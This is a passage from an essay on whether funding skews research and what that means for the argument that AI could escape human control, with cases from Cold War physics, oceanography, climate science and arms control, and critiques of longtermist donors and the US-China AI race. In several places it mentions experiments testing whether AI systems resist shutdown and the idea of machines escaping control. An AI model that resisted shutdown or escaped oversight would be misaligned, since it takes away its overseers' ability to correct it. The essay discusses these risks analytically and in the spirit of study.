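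Someone who counted published findings would think the evidence for the welcome result had grown, from 40 to 56 percent of findings, although nothing the labs were studying had changed. If readers sorted the findings by method, they would still see 60 percent for one and 20 percent for the other, and could then ask which method was better, a question this case leaves open. If the 60 percent method is more accurate, the patron has improved the field by accident. But the patron would have renewed the same labs whichever method was more accurate, so the process is truth-insensitive.

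The size of the field's shift depends on the share of labs the patron funds. Suppose the patron supports only 20 of the 100 labs, split evenly between the methods at the start, and the other 80 never switch methods. Welcome findings would rise to 42 percent after one round and could never pass 44 percent. A patron with a small share can do more damage if the independent labs start copying the successful ones, as the heart researchers did.

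### Measurements in AI research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies industrial selection to technology companies, including AI companies. It also gives an example of how an honest choice of method can determine whether a result counts as significant. Researchers at Meta used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Meta and academics used a stricter threshold in their joint studies of the 2020 American election. Under the stricter threshold, an apparent 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook did not count as significant, but it would have under the lenient one.

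The most detailed measurements come from social media research, though the companies involved also build AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49 percent of the articles had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 13 percent declared a competing interest. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the companies' support, measured in years of funding and collaboration.

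Selection would produce that concentration, but companies may also seek out researchers who are already prominent, and researchers with access to company data may find it easier to publish in *Nature*. The topics are more suggestive of selection, because industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the money redirected anyone.

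Most studies of AI research itself haven't measured whether funding affects its conclusions. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more than unfunded ones, and that their own citations are more insular and favour recent work. This is relevant to selection because influential researchers train and inspire newcomers, but it doesn't show that the papers lean towards their funders' views. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examines which AI models scientists use and build on, across roughly 100,000 papers. Public funding was associated with more use of models that anyone can download, but the source of funding explained less than one percent of the variation in scientists' choices.

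*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on how computers process language, relies on evidence from medicine and nutrition to show that such conflicts skew findings. None of this work compares what researchers conclude about losing control of AI with who paid them. Someone could do for AI risk what Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking, by collecting reviews of the AI-risk argument, having assessors classify the conclusions without seeing the authors' names, and then looking up the funders. The result would not settle whether the money or the opinion came first, but it would give critics and defenders a measure of how closely funding and conclusions are linked.

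### What the critic still has to document

Defenders of AI-risk research often reply that the researchers are sincere. Many plainly are, and this is a good answer to the charge that funders corrupted them. But it doesn't rule out that funders selected them for their views, because every lab in the small case was sincere too. If a donor had spent ten years supporting worried researchers and dropping calm ones, a survey of those still funded would find a lot of honest worry, but we would learn little about AI from it.

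The mechanism does need a funder who prefers one answer and chooses whom to fund accordingly. Both are documented in the heart drug case, where the companies profited if the drugs looked effective and cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found otherwise. Critics who trace the AI-risk argument to the Cold War have documented neither. If the sponsors of early AI selected for anything, it was probably confidence that intelligent machines were coming.

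Present-day philanthropy is a more promising target. Donors who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety presumably think the danger is real, and researchers who think it negligible have little reason to apply to them. Their grantees will therefore be more worried than AI researchers in general, even if the donors never reject anyone for being unworried. That is a good reason not to treat grantees' views as a survey of expert opinion. To show industrial selection, though, a critic would need to know what happened to grantees who came to think the risk was small. If the donors renewed their grants as readily as anyone else's, the charge would be much weaker.

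Critics disagree about which conclusions AI companies want from the research they fund. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction serves the industry by distracting lawmakers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues instead that industries facing regulation gain by denying risks and delaying action. It notes that a prominent paper on evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the paper did not disclose, including one who was Meta's vice president for AI research. A company might want lawmakers to worry about distant dangers and also to doubt the ones that would cost it money now. But a critic would need to find evidence of this in the company's grants and contracts, because the motive alone is consistent with almost any conclusion.

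If companies reward reassuring findings and philanthropists reward alarming ones, their effects on the overall mix of findings may roughly cancel. Suppose two patrons each fund half of the labs in the small case. One renews only labs that get the welcome result, and the other renews only labs that don't. After many rounds, all of the first patron's labs use the 60 percent method and all of the second's use the 20 percent method. Welcome findings again make up 40 percent of the total, as they did at the start, but no two labs with the same patron use different methods.

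The effects of selection also last longer where nobody can run a decisive test. The heart researchers eventually counted deaths, and several who had taken industry money helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were killing people. Nobody can run that kind of trial on a catastrophe that has not happened, so researchers study substitutes, such as whether a model resists shutdown in an experiment, much as cardiologists once studied heartbeats. A funder who wanted either answer would have substitutes to choose from, so it matters who chose the test and whether a different one would have given the same result.

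## What did military money do to other sciences?

Medical researchers can measure a funding effect by comparing drug trials that have a commercial sponsor with trials that don't. Historians of Cold War science often can't make that comparison, because in several fields the military funded nearly everyone. They can still ask whether military money changed the questions scientists worked on, whether secrecy kept results from people who needed them, and whether the results were true. Critics of AI-risk funding mostly have evidence about which questions get studied, but they want to draw conclusions about whether the results are true, so it matters how often a change in research questions has led to false results.

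### Physics

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman published an article on the effect of military money on American physics. Kaiser (2020), discussing Forman's figures in an MIT lecture, reports that the budget for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War, or about 24 percent a year. In 1949, defence-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for basic physics at universities. These agencies included the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but responsible for nuclear weapons. The United States set up a fully civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation, in 1950, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 percent.

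Forman argued that this patronage had drawn physicists away from fundamental problems and towards devices and techniques the military could use. Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied that there was no undistorted physics to compare it with. Physicists had patrons and fashions before the war too, and nobody knows what they would have studied in 1955 with a different sponsor or a twenty-fifth of the money. His *Cold war and hot physics* describes a field that flourished and diversified, both in particle physics and in the branches of electronics that armies wanted.

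His reply is a stronger objection to the word "distorted", which implies that physics had a proper course, than to the claim that the money changed physics. If historians had to observe what would have happened without a patron's money, they could never say that any patron had changed anything. A patron paying 98 percent of the bills almost certainly changed the field.

Later research has made the picture more complicated. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) looks at quantum electronics and quantum optics, which believers in distortion had treated as their best examples, and finds that the scientists who built military devices were working on foundational questions at the same time. Its main case is the physicist Marlan Scully, whose applied and basic research fed each other. (The papers of successful physicists can't tell us which projects other people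 gave up.)

Physics Today's *cold war science* mentions a case on the other side. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of arms control, argued in 2015 that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in materials. An ordinary green laser pointer usually depends on an effect from this field, in which a crystal doubles the frequency of infrared light, and the pointer works whatever the field's origins.

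An essay in Berfrois says historians still "trade barbs" over Forman's charge. The dispute is about which questions physicists pursued, and neither Forman nor Kevles denied that the particles and lasers were real.

### Oceanography

For several decades the US Office of Naval Research was the only patron of American ocean research, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021). In the book, the fullest study of the subject, Oreskes examined whether the Navy's money affected the content of the science and concluded that it did.

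Some of the effects were good. Sonar worked badly where the temperature of the water changed sharply with depth, so the Navy paid oceanographers to study a layer that hardly anyone else had noticed, and this led to an important model of how the deep ocean circulates. Oreskes found that the Navy wanted the submersible *Alvin* for salvaging submarines and studying underwater sound, and that oceanographers could not use it for basic research until it had finished three years of strategic missions. Popular accounts say instead that scientists wanted it to look for hot springs on the sea floor. After the missions, oceanographers did use it to explore the springs, where they found whole communities of animals living on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

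The Navy cared much less about marine biology. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* notes that nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until 2004, and that someone could have done so much sooner. Oreskes calls such gaps "domains of ignorance". Some of them suited the Navy, which had little reason to pay for research on how its own equipment harmed sea life. When the Cold War ended, oceanographers proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud pulses of sound through the water. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might hurt marine mammals, and the oceanographers knew too little biology to answer.

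Secrecy did more damage, because the Navy classified much of the data on the sea floor. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review also titled *Science on a Mission* (2023), explain that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics by preventing scientists from discussing the evidence openly. Some oceanographers got round the rules by blurring their maps before showing them to colleagues without clearance. In the 1960s the geologist Harry Hess resumed almost exactly the work he had been doing in 1938. Oreskes takes this as a sign that he had seen no new data in between, according to Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*. Research by British colleagues prompted him to start again. In this case military patronage delayed the acceptance of a true theory, and scientists outside the Navy's control helped to end the delay.

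Oreskes's clearest example of a scientist bending a conclusion is the advice of an administrator at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who campaigned for burying nuclear waste in the seabed and disputed or disregarded evidence that it might not be safe. If he had succeeded, the government would presumably have funded his research.

She also found that scientists' own accounts of their motives were unreliable. Oceanographers used to joke that they "painted their projects blue", meaning that they invented a naval purpose to get the money. Oreskes argues that more often they persuaded themselves afterwards that military needs had never influenced them. Minsky may have been right that defence money did little harm to AI, but her finding is a good reason to be careful with his assurance, because he too was judging his own field.

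### Carbon dioxide

The idea that burning coal could warm the planet is older than military research grants. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C, though Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, calls the calculations "almost worthless" because the data were poor. In 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, a steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, argued that carbon dioxide in the air had increased by about 10 percent since the 1890s and caused the warming people were noticing.

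Most meteorologists dismissed him. They believed the carbon dioxide and water vapour already in the air blocked all the infrared radiation (the heat the Earth gives off) that extra carbon dioxide could block. They also expected the oceans, which hold about 50 times as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere, to absorb any excess.

Military money paid for much of the research that removed these objections. The armed forces wanted to know how infrared passes through air, partly because heat-seeking missiles depend on it. Gilbert Plass, a physicist working with a Navy-funded group at Johns Hopkins University, realised that the new measurements affected the old theory. The thin upper air holds almost no water vapour, and carbon dioxide there absorbs radiation in narrow lines with gaps between them, so adding carbon dioxide does trap more heat. By the time Plass finished the calculation, he was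 working on weapons problems at Lockheed, and he wrote up his climate results "in the evening", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026).

Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, studied how the oceans absorb carbon dioxide. He had studied seawater in preparation for the nuclear tests at Bikini atoll, and in 1955 the government needed to know where fallout and nuclear waste would end up. He and the chemist Hans Suess concluded at first that the oceans must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Revelle then worked through some chemistry that others had overlooked and found that when the carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10 percent, the total dissolved in surface water rises by only about 1 percent. He taped a short paragraph about this onto his draft, and it nearly contradicts the rest of the paper.

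Callendar's claim that carbon dioxide was accumulating still needed a proper measurement. Revelle hired Charles Keeling to make it, using money from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958. Keeling meant to record a baseline for comparison decades later, but by 1960 he could already see the level rising. During the 1960s, the National Science Foundation took over much of the funding for climate research from the military. Weart writes that since then virtually all scientists have accepted that carbon dioxide is building up and must trap more heat.

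Some research still depended on the military after its funders changed. The US Navy's Antarctic bases remained essential for studying ice sheets, and the Soviet Union's presence in Antarctica was also half military. But Russian and French scientists who drilled through the ice for evidence of past climates had no reason to protect the US Navy's reputation.

Weart and Oreskes appear to disagree about how Navy funding affected climate science. Weart argues that without Cold War money, much of the research would have happened far more slowly or not at all. Oreskes argues that Navy patronage made oceanographers, apart from a few visionaries, late to appreciate the danger of global warming. Both could be right, because Weart is describing a handful of discoveries in the 1950s, while Oreskes is describing the habits of a profession over several decades. Neither account is a reason to doubt that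 carbon dioxide traps heat.

A critic looking for hidden interests in 1960 could have written a persuasive account of who funded global warming research, but it would not have helped anyone judge whether the planet was going to warm. When Revelle told a congressional committee in the 1950s that carbon dioxide might bring severe climate shocks within a century, he was in Washington to ask for more money for geophysics. Von Neumann was developing computer models of the weather with money from all three armed services. Plass made an alarming forecast in 1959 that the world would warm by more than 3 °F by the end of the century, and the real figure was less than half that.

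### Arms control

The scientists in Wilson's *Strange Stability*, which Matias compared with the AI debate, were giving advice about weapons, so observation was less likely to expose their mistakes. Their central idea was strategic stability, a state in which neither side would ever be tempted to strike first. To achieve it, they thought each side should put its missiles in hardened silos and submarines, where the missiles would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate.

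In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson says strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability. He says they then applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He therefore rejects the usual story that independent scientists discovered the theory by logic and used it to restrain the generals. Many of the strategists also represented weapons contractors. Wilson calls them "R&D elites" because they always recommended more research and development.

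Bethe and Garwin attacked a missile defence system while working for weapons makers. Matias quotes Wilson's name for their position, the "doctrine of development without deployment", which helps explain how they could do both. A scientist could oppose deploying a weapon and still be paid to improve it, so they gave up less by publishing their article than it seemed.

In an extract from the book, Wilson (2025) also shows that the term "deterrence" came from criminology and that lawyers brought it into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, who had led the Justice Department's criminal division, introduced the word to the nuclear debate in 1951. Some criminologists had doubted that criminals weigh costs and benefits before acting. This history is a good reason to ask whether a government in a crisis would weigh them, but we can't answer that question from the history.

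The arms controllers argued that disarmament would be dangerous because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson replies in the interview that this was "very convenient" for the research organisations they represented. He is right, but whether the argument is sound depends on how soon inspectors would notice the rearming and how fast other countries could catch up. Nobody could check, because the superpowers never disarmed. The public had to rely on the experts' judgement, so the experts' contracts were much more relevant to their argument than Plass's job at Lockheed was to the absorption of infrared.

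Wilson suspects that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites. He calls this a hunch and points out that the arrangements he uncovered were hidden at the time.

### What the Pentagon asks of AI researchers

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) describe in detail what the US military has recently wanted from AI research. They began with 46,175 grant solicitations, which are government calls for proposals, and kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They made these searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programmes from year to year, used software to sort passages by topic, and then read a selection closely. They describe their results as indicative, and the calls show what the department hoped to fund, not what it paid for or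 what the researchers found.

Widder and colleagues mainly conclude that the line between basic and applied research gives academics less distance from war than they imagine. One fellowship, for example, invites "blue sky" proposals with no particular application in mind, but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call for basic research is about an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Academics also influence the calls, since new techniques appeared in them shortly after becoming prominent among academics. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment".

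They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funder praises a method, admits that it fails in realistic conditions, and calls for research to fix it. In one call from 2021, the funder mentions the dramatic success of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward) at games such as chess, then questions whether it applies to problems of practical interest.

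A critic could fairly say that AI safety research fits this pattern. A researcher who tells a donor that AI will be enormously powerful but that nobody knows how to control it is also describing a success with one problem and asking for money. But researchers can use this pattern when the problem is real. A 2018 call cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, and deep learning was indeed fragile then.

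In the calls that Widder and colleagues quote, the department worries that machines will break down in unfamiliar conditions or that soldiers won't trust them. It does not appear to worry that the machines will become too capable to control. Widder and colleagues were not looking for that fear, so its absence is weak evidence, but their paper does not support the claim that the Pentagon pays for it. The department also seems to have less influence over the field than the military had over physics in Forman's account, since deep learning took over even though several of the department's calls forbade it.

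### If patronage alone were enough

The Navy paid for research that Plass and Revelle relied on in their work on global warming. That link between money and finding is far better documented than any link between the Pentagon and the fear of uncontrollable machines. If Cold War military funding were enough to discredit a conclusion, it would discredit the physics of global warming. A critic who accepts that physics has to name a difference between the two cases besides funding, and show that it counts against the AI-risk argument.

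| Possible difference | Global warming | The AI-risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is older than the military money | Yes: Arrhenius, 1896 | Yes: Butler, 1863 |
| The military wanted this conclusion | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Separate kinds of evidence supported it early on | Yes: infrared absorption, seawater chemistry, air samples | No: mainly reasoning |
| A measurement could have shown it to be wrong | Yes: Keeling's | Not for the argument as a whole |

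The first two rows don't help the critic. The American Institute of Physics history says the military had "bought an answer to a question it had never thought to ask", and the military's indifference is a good reason to trust the answer. The sponsors of early AI were apparently just as indifferent to whether anyone would lose control of it.

The other two rows support a much better reply. Nobody has to take Plass's word for global warming any more, because other people measured carbon dioxide with other instruments and other sponsors' money, and Keeling's measurements could have shown no rise. The findings also changed when the evidence did, which would not have happened if the process had been insensitive to the truth. Revelle and Suess started with the reassuring answer, and Revelle then found the chemistry that undermined it.

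The AI-risk argument had no such history in the Cold War. The agreement among its early writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Turing had read Butler and Good had talked with Turing. Even without these contacts, reasoning from the same premises would not have counted as replicating a result. Four accountants who add up the same wrong figures will also agree on the total. Good did change his mind about whether the machine would be docile, but not because of an experiment.

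A critic can conclude that the arms controllers are a better comparison than Plass. Like AI-risk researchers, they were forecasting a catastrophe that nobody had seen, using concepts that each expert could interpret as he liked. The public could not check their forecasts, so it mattered who was paying. Holman and Bruner used a model to show that a funder can also change which experts the public hears from without corrupting anyone.

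This is a serious answer, and the two cases are unequal, but it depends mainly on the lack of measurements. Butler's letter had no patron and was as untested as anything Good wrote for a defence institute. The belief that people would keep control of machines far more capable than themselves was also untested, so the same complaint applies to anyone who was confident of it. The money adds to the complaint only if it favoured one answer. Wilson can show that arms controllers had ties to contractors who gained from their advice, but nobody has shown this for the early warnings about AI.

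The critic must also show that the tests are still missing. Researchers can now run experiments on some steps of the argument, such as whether an AI system resists being switched off, so a complaint about the evidence available in 1965 may not apply to today's evidence.

In 1956 nobody had replicated Plass's Navy-funded research, and Keeling had not yet started the continuous record that would show carbon dioxide accumulating. The sensible response was to leave the question open and pay for the measurements, although a critic could have dismissed Plass's conclusion as military-funded and unreplicated. His conclusion held up, but that doesn't mean other untested warnings from the period deserved belief. In the mid-1950s von Neumann, who had some of the same sponsors, warned that "climatological warfare" could become more potent than nuclear war, and no country has come close to managing it.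 Someone who knew only that the Navy had supported both men could not have told which of them to believe.

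## What does ideology critique add to a story about origins?

Many critics of the AI-risk argument care less about who paid for it in 1964 than about whom it helps now. They say it flatters billionaires, pushes America into a race with China, or distracts lawmakers from the harm AI companies already do. These complaints are about the argument's effects, so critics could make them even if nobody had ever funded it. They belong to ideology critique, which criticises a set of beliefs for what it hides, what interests it serves and how it arose.

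### Errors, functions and origins

In a 1981 book, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three grounds on which critics call a set of beliefs ideological: its errors, its function and its origin. Eagleton (1994) reprinted part of the book in his anthology *Ideology*.

The errors Geuss has in mind go deeper than getting a fact wrong. People may present a value judgement as a fact, or mistake one group's interest for everyone's. They may treat something people do as a natural process that nobody can stop. An AI executive who says superhuman machines are coming whatever anyone decides might be making this mistake, since companies have to decide to build them. People may also fail to notice that they are making a belief true by acting on it. Geuss imagines a society that thinks the members of some group are lazy and unintelligent, and treats them in ways that make them so.

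The function that matters most to these critics is support for an unjust distribution of power, and Geuss distinguishes supporting power from justifying it. If people believe that their rulers are ruthless and that resistance is hopeless, the belief helps the rulers stay in charge, but nobody could use it to show that they deserve to. The belief may also be true. Geuss explains in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) that this is a difficulty for critical theorists, who want to say that ideologies are delusions and not merely nasty. He suggests that people are deluded in the relevant sense if they would give the belief up on learning what it does. That test may work for a loyalty or an attitude, but it works badly for a prediction, since people don't drop a forecast of rain on learning that it helps umbrella sellers.

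Geuss is more cautious about origins than many who use his categories. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, describe origin-based critiques as purporting to give conclusive reasons to reject an ideology. Geuss thinks an unsavoury history is usually only a reason to examine a belief with extra care. He allows one possible exception, for beliefs that people hold only from motives they could not admit to themselves. If they admitted the motive, they would see that they had no reason left to hold the belief. A donor who accepted the AI-risk argument because it made him feel like a hero would be such a case only if, after admitting this, he examined the argument and found no reason to accept it.

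### How a true belief can do harm

Two later philosophers disagree about whether an ideology has to contain a mistake. Tommie Shelby, who writes mainly about racism, defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and unspoken judgements that helps to create or maintain injustice by misrepresenting important social facts. In an example from Buchanan and Levinson that fits this definition, the stereotype that Black Americans are naturally dangerous helps to excuse police violence against them, which it could not do if people knew it was false.

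Sally Haslanger uses the term cultural *technē* for the stock of concepts, stories and habits through which people in a society coordinate with one another. She counts a *technē* as ideological when it organises people unjustly or prevents them from seeing what is valuable. It can do this even if every statement in it is true. In a society that punishes assertive women, many women may well behave submissively, and someone who remarks on it may be reporting accurately. But listeners will tend to conclude that women are submissive by nature, and go on punishing those who are assertive.

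The AI-risk argument could be sound and still do the kind of harm Haslanger describes. Suppose people really could lose control of AI, and a legislature spends its only hearings on AI discussing that risk while a welfare office keeps using software that wrongly cuts off poor families' benefits. Nobody has deceived the legislators, but they have no time left to discuss the software. The families have a fair complaint, and the remedy is to hold more hearings. Matias's suspicion about the word "safety" is similar. If officials use the word only for controlling future machines, they can say many true things about AI safety without mentioning the families.

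Critics who follow Shelby have a harder task because they would have to find something false in the AI-risk argument and show that this falsehood, not just general excitement about AI, helps sustain an injustice. To do that, they would have to return to the five steps.

### Does an idea persist because it benefits someone?

Critics often make a stronger claim, that the idea persists *because* it serves certain people. This is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. Such explanations are puzzling because an idea's benefits come after the idea, so they can't have produced it in the first place.

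The political theorist Jon Elster made the standard objection in 1982, in an essay that Eagleton also reprints. Elster argued that there is no general reason to suppose that an interest explains every belief that serves it. He borrows an example from the historian Paul Veyne. Dependent labourers in the ancient world could see that their food and safety came from their master, so they concluded that they would be lost in a world without masters. This belief was very convenient for the masters, but they did not need to spread it, because the labourers had arrived at it themselves by generalising from their own position.

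Elster's main opponent was G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who worried about having chosen Oxford over Harvard. Cohen thought people could reasonably accept a functional explanation before knowing its mechanism. For example, naturalists could be right that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, even before Darwin explained how this could happen. In Cohen's view, such an explanation is supported by a general law of the form "whenever a feature would have a certain useful effect, the feature appears."

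Elster replied that researchers can't use such a law to tell a real connection from a coincidence. Cohen answered that they could with suitable comparisons and experiments, but Elster doubted that they could choose the right ones without already knowing something about the mechanism. For example, after ChatGPT came out, AI companies became much more valuable and many more people began to worry about AI. The new technology could have caused both trends, but someone who saw only the trends might conclude that the worry existed to raise the companies' value.

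Cohen made another suggestion, which Elster was not sure how to answer. Perhaps the masters would have used force if the labourers had been rebellious, so something would have kept the masters in power either way. We could then say that whatever kept them in power was there because it protected them. Elster pointed out that this would not explain the labourers' belief, since force would have protected the masters just as well. Likewise, a critic might think that if talk of extinction had not helped the AI industry, the industry would have found another story that did, such as a race with China or a cure for cancer. That might help explain why governments treat the industry gently, but it would not explain why anyone fears losing control of machines.

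Cohen seems right that a pattern can be good evidence before anyone knows what produces it. Medical researchers had grounds to suspect sponsors after comparing thousands of drug trials, even without knowing what the sponsors were doing. But the critics of AI-risk funding are examining one idea with one history, so they have no such pattern to rely on and need to name a mechanism.

### Selective funding as the mechanism

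Srinivasan gives the two obvious ways an idea's effects could explain its use in a footnote. Either somebody deliberately introduces the idea for its effects, or some process selects ideas that have those effects, much as natural selection does with bones. She leaves open what that process might be in a society.

Selective funding is a good answer, and Elster suggested it himself. He wrote that theories in the social sciences are often hard to test, so interests can have some influence on which ones get money and survive. His example is an old rivalry between French and Italian criminologists, which the Norwegian scholar Tove Stang Dahl had studied. Elster thought both schools were more or less worthless as science. The Italians lost because their theory left so little room for free will that judges and prison experts, who had to believe criminals deserved punishment, could not use it.

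Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection shows how money can do this even among honest researchers. For funding to explain why an idea persists by its benefits, four things have to happen:

1. Several ideas compete, and the evidence does not settle which is right.
2. One of them benefits a group that has money.
3. The group supports people who hold that idea because of the benefit.
4. The support lets those people publish, teach and recruit, so their idea outlasts its rivals.

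Critics of AI-risk funding can document that the argument was hard to test for decades and that large donations helped its supporters to teach and recruit. They have much less evidence that the donors paid because they benefited from the idea. If a donor reads Bostrom, becomes frightened and spends a fortune on the problem, his money may well keep the idea alive, but he is acting from conviction rather than self-interest. (Even a sincere donor's funding doesn't depend on whether the idea is true if a bad argument would have frightened him just as much.) The critic has to show that the donor gains something from the idea and would stop paying if he didn't.

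### Crary on the donors

Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) comes closest to showing this. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions. Its defenders often argue from numbers. If ten trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten million lives on average, more than almost any charity could hope to save today.

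Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, thinks this arithmetic is empty because it assumes that someone can add up well-being from no particular point of view, without knowing anything about the injustices that connect the people involved. She also objects that it leads longtermists to neglect problems such as climate change. Two of the best-known longtermists, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, treat AI and engineered diseases as more urgent because these seem likelier to kill everyone. Ord admits that a damaged environment could cause political chaos and make the other dangers worse, so Crary does not see why climate change should rank below them. She suspects that rogue AI appeals to longtermists partly because they can work on the problem with the tools they already have.

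Crary then explains why longtermism, which she considers a poor theory, has done so well. In her view, it succeeded because it suits the economic system in which its donors became rich. It lets them think of themselves as saviours of the world without questioning that system. Crary accepts that many longtermists are sincere, but she rightly says that their sincerity does not answer her criticism.

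An idea's fit with the economic system doesn't explain how it gets funded, since plenty of ideas that pose no threat to the system get little money. Flattering donors is a plausible mechanism, but Crary still has trouble explaining why longtermism drew money and attention that might have gone to malaria nets. By her own account, the older effective altruism was just as comfortable with existing institutions, so being harmless to them can't be what gave longtermism the advantage. Flattery doesn't clearly distinguish the two either, because paying for malaria nets can also make a rich person feel like a saviour. To settle the matter, she would need to know how donors chose between similar projects, for instance whether they turned down equally alarming research that blamed their own businesses.

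The AI-risk argument also doesn't depend on longtermism. Even someone who gave no weight to people not yet born would have reason enough to avoid a catastrophe that killed everyone now alive. If Crary is right, donors should perhaps move money from AI to climate change, and philosophers should stop multiplying trillions of possible future lives by tiny probabilities. But that wouldn't change whether a machine had a reason to resist being switched off.

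### The race with China

In 2023 Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* accused the same movement of helping to bring about the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on China's access to advanced computer chips. Many commentators attributed the restrictions to ordinary protectionists and opponents of China, but Jacobin named longtermists as key players who feared what an authoritarian government might do with advanced AI.

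Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* has more detail. It draws on reporting by *Wired* that traced the key work on the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy funded the think tank, and also RAND, whose draft paper inspired Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to propose that democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The article is unflattering to some of the foundation's grantees, so it deserves a little extra trust on this point.)

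But the idea of a race is older than these controls, and other people did more to spread it. American alarm began in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors cited the race when asking for more military spending on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

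The argument for racing also leaves out half of the AI-risk argument. Both assume that enormously capable machines are coming, but someone who wants America to win must think the winner will be able to control them, because there is no benefit in being first to build a machine that escapes control. Someone could combine the two arguments by saying that careful people should build the machines first and then take precautions, and Amodei's proposal seems to rest on something like this. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to take adequate precautions, so he wants everyone to stop.

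Transformer also shows how easily people use the race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to keep chips from China. Under President Trump, David Sacks used it to argue for selling them, so that the world would run on American technology. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used it against a rule that came out of the AI-risk argument, paying for a website that warned that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". That bill on catastrophic risks, which Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release.

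The belief in an AI race may be an error of the kind Geuss described, because acting on it can make it true. China's main plan for AI does not mention superhuman intelligence, according to Transformer, and is mostly about spreading ordinary AI through the economy. If the US treats AI development as a race to superintelligence and cuts off China's supply of chips, China has a reason to start racing. A participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that America's new plan for AI "dominance" had made things very hard for Chinese colleagues who wanted safety rules. People who fear losing control of AI and supported the chip controls have to consider that they may have made cooperation harder. Whether the controls were still worthwhile is a hard policy question.

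### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Kayser-Bril, who works for the Berlin-based organisation AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He writes that most industries have copied them since, and that even the nuclear industry played down its catastrophes. He sees AI executives as the exception because they advertise the catastrophes their technology could cause.

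Kayser-Bril thinks technology executives warn of extinction to make present harms look small and to present themselves as the only people who can manage the technology. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated words about extinction from a statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. By his account, a few months later she was pushing to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. Kayser-Bril says the executives could have secretly agreed to tell this story, but he thinks it more likely that they noticed how well it worked and kept telling it.

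In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to accusations like this one on Astral Codex Ten. He lists three versions of the charge: that the warnings are hype for the product, that they distract from present harms, and that they are meant to win rules which shut out smaller competitors. He calls all three clearly false. Experts without company ties are as worried as those inside, in his view, and he cites a large survey of AI researchers as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize in 2018 for their work on deep learning. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million. (Alexander and Kokotajlo later wrote a well-known AI forecast together, so he is not a neutral judge of this witness.)

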